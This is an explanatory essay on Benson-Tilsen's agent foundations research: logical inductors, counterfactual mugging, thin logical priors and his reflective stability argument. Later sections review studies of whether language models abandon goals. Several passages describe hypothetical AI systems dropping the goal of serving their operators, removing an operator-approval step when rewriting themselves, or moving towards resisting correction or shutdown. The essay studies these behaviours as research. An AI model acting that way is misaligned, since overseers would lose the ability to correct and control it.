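*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* tries to replace proof search with learning. It uses a universal inductor, a version of the logical inductor that Garrabrant defined in *Universal Inductors*. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each bit can stand for the truth of a sentence, so conditioning on the axioms of Peano arithmetic turns the universal inductor into a logical inductor for arithmetic. The universal inductor has a coherent probability distribution at every time step, not only in the limit, which makes conditional probabilities easier to use.

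Benson-Tilsen considers agents numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each of which takes a single action without observing anything first. Agent n has a utility function Uₙ, which scores a world by its first n bits. Each trader in the market also receives a possible action as input, so it can make different predictions for different actions. The market therefore has a separate set of prices, Pₙ[a], for each action a.

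Agent n makes its choice in four steps:

1. It works out what each agent from 1 to n − 1 did, by recomputing that agent's prices and the action aᵢ that they led to.
2. It adds to the market's history only the prices for the action each agent took, Pᵢ[aᵢ].
3. For each action a that it could take itself, it collects the traders' orders given a and finds the market prices Pₙ[a]. How much a trader can spend depends on its record so far, which the agent calculates using the actions that earlier agents actually took.
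4. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, Σ Pₙ[a](σ) · Uₙ(σ), where the sum covers all strings σ of n bits.

An agent is "logically previous" to another if it has a lower number. If i is less than n, agent n can compute everything agent i did, so it can treat the results as experience. The agents don't have to run at different times or interact.

The method guarantees that the prices for the actions actually taken, Pₙ[aₙ], form a universal inductor, which no efficient trader can exploit even if it can see those actions. It doesn't guarantee this for the prices of other actions. Suppose every agent faces the choice between $5 and $10, and the early prices imply that the $10 bill pays nothing. Each agent takes the $5, so predictions about the $10 are never tested. Traders who are wrong about the $10 never lose money, and a trader who knows better can't profit by correcting the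 price. Benson-Tilsen expected this problem, writing that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" but seemed a natural baseline.

The post received no comments, but Garrabrant described the same obstacle in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, where even a very simple agent that uses a logical inductor can fail to choose 10 over 5.

One fix would be to make each agent act at random, say, one time in a hundred, so that the market tests predictions about every action. The agent running the chemical plant would then sometimes open an unsafe valve. The results of random actions could also differ from those of deliberate ones. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might fill the box for an agent that leaves the $1,000 on purpose but not for one that leaves it by chance.

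### A bet on a digit of pi

Even an agent with accurate counterfactuals would have to decide when to use what it has learned. Suppose a predictor has computed a distant digit of pi that the agent has not. If the digit is odd, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is even, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. The bet is a version of one in Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), where the agent pays on an even digit.

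Before computing the digit, the agent gives odd and even a probability of one half each. A policy of paying is then worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But suppose the agent computes the digit, finds that it is odd, and then hears the request. Paying now costs $100 and brings no benefit, so an agent that acts on its latest beliefs refuses. Its earlier self would want to prevent this by rewriting the agent's code, so the agent is not reflectively stable.

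Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in goals. The earlier agent cares about worlds in which the digit is even, in the sense that it will give up money in the odd worlds to gain money in the even ones. The later agent no longer cares about the even worlds in this sense. If a coin decides the bet, the solution is an updateless agent, which always chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before the toss. The policy specifies what to do after seeing heads or tails. For a digit of pi, the agent would need a starting distribution that leaves the digit uncertain, however long the agent has been running.

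Once a logical inductor has learned the result of a computation, it is too late to get a sensible answer about what it would have believed if the result had been different. Benson-Tilsen's example is the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi. On day 10, a universal inductor given the axioms of arithmetic assigns a probability of about 50% to that digit being 0. By day 10¹⁰⁰, the probability is close to 0 or 1, because traders have computed the digit and their orders have moved the price.

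Stopping the inductor on day 10 would keep it from learning the digit, but also from learning almost everything else. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) illustrates what a better solution must do. The agent should pay when the predictor asks, but if someone offers it an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should compute the digit and bet accordingly.

### Thin logical priors

Benson-Tilsen asks for a thin logical prior, a starting distribution over logical facts with four properties:

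- It is updateless. Calculating its probabilities more precisely must not bring in new logical facts, such as the digit.
- It knows the consequences of policies well enough to choose between them.
- It can learn from computations. Given the result of a computation, it should draw sensible conclusions, however much computing time the agent has.
- It is "thin, not small". A small prior would be a limited set of beliefs that the agent computes once and uses to decide what to compute next. The results of that computation then determine what follows. Such an agent is stable in a trivial way, but all anyone can say about its later behaviour is that it seemed best at the start.

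The prior could be an ordinary probability distribution that the agent conditions on the results of computations. If o is a set of results and ψ is a further result, this means that

P[o and ψ](φ) = P[o](φ and ψ) / P[o](ψ).

Benson-Tilsen also allows a more general system that breaks this rule. P[o](φ) would then be the agent's best guess about φ in a hypothetical world where the computations came out as o describes, whether or not they did. For the bet, the agent needs to consider a world for each of the two possible digits, and one of these worlds is logically impossible.

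The prior can include some logical facts from the beginning without causing instability, which comes only from facts the agent learns later. An agent that has always known the digit would refuse to pay, but no earlier version of it would have wanted it to pay.

Readers of the earlier posts on the bet had questioned whether it makes sense, because if the digit is odd, the predictor has to decide what the agent would have done had it been even. In Nesov's version, the predictor edits the agent's code, replacing the result of the digit calculation with another value. One reader asked how this would work if the bet were about whether 0 is odd, and argued that the answer would depend on how the predictor was programmed, so no decision procedure could be stable across all such bets. Nesov replied that knowledge of a digit of pi comes from one place in the code, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects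 far more of it. He thought the second edit would be harder, but not different in principle.

A reply to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that the predictor look for proofs that the agent pays if the digit is even and proofs that it does not, and accept whichever conclusion had the shorter proof. Another reader objected that this rule could penalise an agent for no good reason if the digit were very easy to work out. Benson-Tilsen accepted that counterfactuals may be partly subjective, in which case a good thin prior might depend on human judgement and not be purely mathematical.

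A commenter on his post thought there should be a solution if the prior only had to be "not actively bad" rather than correct. The commenter was more worried about what traders learn out of sight. Some traders might have goals of their own and predict badly on purpose to influence the agent, so its judgements at any finite time might not be trustworthy even if they are in the limit. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this version of the problem was probably more widely useful. He found the decision problem compelling for the apparent paradox that an agent's goals have to change because it has to learn logical facts. He wondered whether maximizing expected utility might be the wrong aim.

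### Later attempts

The most direct workaround is to choose policies using a logical inductor's prices from an early day. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, found that an early inductor's uncertainty about what a predictor will do can be useful, because its probabilities can still reflect that the prediction depends on the agent's policy. In the bet on pi, an agent that chooses its policy using an inductor that gives the digit even odds would pay. The right day is hard to pick because the prices are chaotic if it is too early, and if it is too late, they already reflect facts that the agent needs to ignore. Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" that gives no insight into the problem.

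More recent work has continued to develop updateless decision theory. *UDT1.01*, a series of posts from 2024, adapts the theory to agents with limited computing power and includes an algorithm. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would preserve its own properties over time and sketches positive results for several versions of the theory. Its agents avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem because they maximize expected utility and do not have to prove that their actions are good.

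## His later judgement of the programme

Benson-Tilsen called reflective stability crucial when he listed his requirements for a decision theory, but it was only one of them. By June 2024, he saw it as the basic problem of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. In *TsviBT's Shortform* (2024), he argued that alignment researchers had never understood it. He said they associated it with guarantees or with theories of ideal rationality, while his own argument uses no mathematics.

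### Why most features of a mind would not last

Benson-Tilsen argues in six steps:

1. A highly capable mind has some source of knowledge.
2. That source involves deep change in the mind.
3. A lot of deep change means that many strong "goal-pursuits" are acting on everything in the mind.
4. Under such forces, nothing persists unless something makes it persist. This applies to constraints, architectures, data formats and ways of thinking.
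5. Anyone who wants a feature to last, such as the machine not killing everyone, therefore has to know what sort of thing can last and in what surroundings. Most things can't.
6. The same goes for whatever determines the mind's goals. It has to work in a way that also keeps it in place.

The second step is easiest to accept for discoveries that replace old ideas. A machine that learns the boiling point of another liquid can store the number and carry on as before. But suppose eighteenth-century chemists built a machine and told it never to release phlogiston, the substance they thought escaped from burning things. If the machine works out modern chemistry, it will find that phlogiston doesn't exist and will have to decide what the rule now forbids. Benson-Tilsen makes the similar, more general point that an agent with ambiguous values has to choose how to resolve the ambiguity, and so chooses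 its values.

The fourth step doesn't require the machine to dislike its constraints. Suppose the planning routine at the chemical plant waits for an operator's approval before it opens a valve. If the controller later writes itself a faster routine, the new routine will include the wait only if the controller has some reason to put it there.

Benson-Tilsen still considers the older research on decision theory, reflective probability and tiling relevant. Tiling is the study of agents that build successors sharing their goals and ways of reasoning. But he thinks his argument is simpler than that research and closer to the root of the problem. He also objects to treating the research's failure as a reason to try another approach to alignment, because any other approach will have to deal with the same basic problem.

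### Where the argument is weakest

He allows for exceptions and "possible escape routes", and today's language models may be one. People normally run these models with fixed weights, the numbers set during training. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) studies agents that gain knowledge by storing lessons from earlier tasks in memory, while their weights stay the same. Their behaviour can still drift as disturbances to their state accumulate, but the paper's theory uses hard limits on resources to control the total effect.

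Training changes a model's weights deeply and gives the model most of its knowledge. It does this by adjusting the weights to improve a score, which doesn't require the model to have goals of its own. So deep change can happen without the goal-pursuits of the third step, at least while people decide how the training runs. The third step becomes more plausible if models take over those decisions.

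Benson-Tilsen could reply that his argument concerns only highly capable minds, but that reply is harder to make than it was in 2024. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), a post by an academic mathematician, describes colleagues' alarm at daily news of amateurs getting GPT to prove career-defining theorems.

Goals also seem to be an exception to the fourth step. An agent that wants something usually has a reason to go on wanting it, because a future self with the same goal will do more to achieve it. However, this would preserve bad goals as well as good ones, and it doesn't protect some of the features that people most want in a machine. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) cites early research on agents that maximize expected utility, which failed to find a utility function that would make an agent pursue some outside aim, leave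 it indifferent to shutdown, and survive the agent's changes to itself. The paper also mentions a newer approach based on gaps in an agent's preferences, but this would work only if those preferences generalized extremely reliably.

### How a language model might drop a goal

Lucassen and colleagues note that problems of this kind are not obvious in current language models. They wanted to know whether the problems would appear before models could take over alignment research. If not, people could leave them to the models.

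They picture an agent's plan as a stack of goals, from the most general to the most specific. At the chemical plant, the stack might be: do what the operators want, keep the plant running, repair the pump, order a new seal. If the seal is out of stock, the agent has to step back and find another way to repair the pump. Ideally, an agent would step back exactly when replanning from some level of the stack, using everything it now knows, would change what it does next. An agent that steps back earlier wastes time working out the same plan again, and one that waits longer wastes time on a plan it will abandon.

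This rule applies to every level of the stack, including the top. Suppose an agent would give up "do what the operators want" if it ever examined that goal. It may behave well for a long time because it hasn't examined the goal. But an agent that follows the rule perfectly will examine the goal as soon as doing so would change its next action, and will then drop it. Lucassen and colleagues don't expect real agents to follow the rule exactly, because replanning from every level before each action would be slow, but they expect agents to come closer to it as they get better at long tasks.

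The mechanism requires only ordinary skill at planning, not the deep change in Benson-Tilsen's second step. But it assumes that the agent's good behaviour rests on a goal the agent would reject on reflection, and the dispute is over whether this is true of language models.

In one of three experiments, Lucassen and colleagues measured how closely models follow the rule when they solve quadratic equations. They told each model to start by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They then went back through the written solution and asked the model at intervals whether it should change its approach. GPT-4 became much more likely to say yes just before the point where it had switched, as the rule predicts. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, did not.

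The researchers meant to use only equations that do not factor, so that switching would mean giving up a failing strategy. But both solutions printed in the paper are for equations that do factor. One is 2x² − 32x + 78 = 0, which a model correctly factored to get the roots 13 and 3 before recommending a different approach. Some of the switches were therefore not responses to failure. The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question, and the researchers had no good reason to prefer one wording over another.

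Another experiment tested whether models would correct their own preferences. The researchers asked each model to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences could pay for a series of trades and end up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers showed each model one of its own cycles and asked whether to keep it, GPT-4 always chose to remove the cycle, while GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept it.

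Lucassen and colleagues infer that a more capable model may be more likely to abandon an unstable goal once it considers that goal. However, ranking cards in a cycle is a mistake for anyone trying to win, and a model that corrects such mistakes may be no more willing to give up an aim it acquired in training. The researchers also interpret GPT-4's smaller number of cycles in two ways. The model might be approaching stable preferences that still allow people to correct it, though theorists have not managed to describe such preferences. Or it might be moving towards resisting correction, but would start to resist only once very few inconsistencies remained.

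The remaining experiment, a gambling task with three levers, showed no obvious trend. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no model reliably settled on the best lever. Lucassen and colleagues call their results "very preliminary".

*Reflect* (2026) provides later, indirect evidence. It tests a method that guides a model's answers with a written list of principles. In one test, the researchers replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in the list and gave the model 500 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model became more combative in tone and refused 12% of the requests. The researchers read its answers and found that it had not complied with the truly harmful requests. Its training therefore still held it back despite a direct instruction to the contrary. But the model had no opportunity to change its own goals, and reflective stability concerns what happens when a model does.

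### The concepts he thinks are missing

In September 2023, Benson-Tilsen argued that researchers don't yet have the concepts they need to think clearly about minds. One example is corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. In the version he finds compelling, the AI believes that it is flawed, that its methods for correcting its flaws may also be flawed, and that the people trying to fix it are doing something good. This description uses ordinary words like "flaw" and "correct" at the limits of their meaning. The utility function, the main technical concept available for evaluating outcomes, reproduces only some of the behaviour the description suggests.

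Researchers can keep using such a concept loosely, drop it, or replace it with a clear concept that covers part of it. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the last option with honesty. A researcher hopes to make an AI safe by making it honest, and trains a second system to report what the AI believes. The training works for facts that people can check, such as where the cheese is in a maze, but it may not work for ideas that are new to people, where they would need it most. According to Benson-Tilsen, honesty seemed promising because an honest mind would report from the same viewpoint it uses to make its plans. A separate reporting system lacks that advantage from the start.

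He proposed working on all the relevant concepts at once, a method he called a hermeneutic net. He thought questioning them one at a time would fail because each depends on others that are just as confused. For each concept, researchers would collect examples, intuitions, existing formal versions and statements that a better version should make true, and note any contradictions. Someone working on corrigibility could then draw on preliminary work on "flaw", "self" and "trying". Benson-Tilsen called the method "the obvious thing to try" and did not claim it would work.

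Success would also be hard to recognise. The new concepts must be good enough for building an aligned AI, but Benson-Tilsen points out that researchers can state this requirement only in the concepts they already have, so their statement of it will not be quite right.

Benson-Tilsen later wrote a page of advice for people who want to work on the hardest parts of alignment. He warns that those who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" will be looking under the streetlight, where it is easy to see, instead of where the problem is. He recommends inventing complete proposals for safe and useful AI and working out the fundamental reasons each one fails. Most of his own posts for MIRI were about components, but he advises beginners mostly to avoid starting with a component, such as a decision theory with some desirable property, because they won't learn to notice when a proposal has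 only moved the difficulty somewhere else.

He also tells newcomers not to expect to find the important problems by reading, because the field has not managed to state them. "There's no list," he writes, although he had published a list of requirements and an open problem himself. He gives this advice as his opinion after about ten years of trying, without evidence or justification. He thinks raising human intelligence would be a better investment.

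In 2026, he gave a similar verdict in the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*. A reader recalled that MIRI had once presented alignment to mathematicians as a mathematical problem, and asked him, Demski, Garrabrant and others about the state of the work. Benson-Tilsen replied that three times all the alignment research he knew of from the past two decades still wouldn't come close to solving alignment. He called this "very rough and grim". He didn't think it was feasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter, since few seem inclined to stay with a difficult question for years, but he added that he might be deluded.

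Doom Debates titled part of its October 2025 interview with him "The State of AI Alignment Research: 0% Progress", though the wording may be the host's. The 2026 estimate covers experimental research on existing models as well as MIRI's mathematics, so he was not singling out agent foundations.

### Whether the mathematics is about real agents

Another commenter in the 2026 discussion criticised the mathematics more specifically, calling many of the problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". Programs are so varied that it is hard to prove much about them in general, yet agent foundations has relied on such proofs from the start. The commenter's example of an ill-defined problem was finding something that behaves like a counterlogical, a claim about what would follow if a logical truth were false. No such thing exists, so researchers must use philosophical argument to decide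 what properties it should have. A working mathematician agreed with the criticism.

It applies well to Benson-Tilsen's thin logical prior, a list of desired properties without a known object that has them. It applies less well to his proof about expectations, because Christiano had already replaced an impossible condition with a precise, achievable one.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) hopes to make progress in a similar way. Its founders come from cryptography and other fields where researchers have turned vague ideas into exact definitions and then into working mechanisms. They want to do the same for AI safety, so that people can analyse a system's guarantees before using it. They argue that testing can find failures but cannot rule out whole classes of them, and that an impossibility result may show that a problem needs restating. If Benson-Tilsen's 2024 argument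 is right, this approach is limited, because a guarantee will hold only while the system keeps the features the proof relies on.

Other critics doubt that the mathematics has any connection with real systems. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is "really, really skeptical" of abstract work on decision theory. Alex Altair (2025), an agent foundations researcher, defends the work in *Agent foundations*. He describes it as neither mathematics nor science, because it uses mathematics to understand something in the real world. He argues that it is too early to ask for experiments, because powerful agents don't exist yet and building one to study would be too dangerous. He thinks researchers already have the information they need about agents but don't understand it well enough, and compares them to Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation without experiments.

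The longest reply came from an anonymous reader, who pointed out that researchers can already test their theories on humans and current AI models. If a theory of agents doesn't apply to either, there is little reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. The reader quoted Soares, who himself expects the first minds people build to be a tangle with no clearly separate goal. The reader also thought computation might be unusual in having such a neat mathematical theory, so Turing's success may not be a good guide. Two others questioned the history, since Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers. Altair replied that he was not very confident about this.

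A commenter called aysja answered that many basic scientific concepts began as pure thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, and that most experiments come to nothing too. The anonymous reader replied that those theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them and corrected or discarded the ones that failed. Altair accepted the need for contact with reality. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions are realistic, but after a little over three years he does not yet have a theory that makes strong enough claims to test. The disagreement is therefore partly about patience, and it is hard to settle because a researcher with no testable theory after three years could be making slow progress or none.

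The anonymous reader had quoted Richard Ngo's earlier scepticism, but Ngo said he had since changed his mind dramatically and now thought that even sociology and ethics should be treated much more like physics. Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which deals with energies too extreme to test. Altair said he was aiming for predictions about current and near-future systems, and Showell asked for examples.

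Cole Wyeth gave the example of his own prediction that language models, without extra training, would approximate Solomonoff induction (AIXI's prediction method) reasonably well, which they apparently do. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". The example also concerns only how an agent predicts its environment, whereas Benson-Tilsen's posts were mostly about how an agent can trust its own reasoning and choose its actions.
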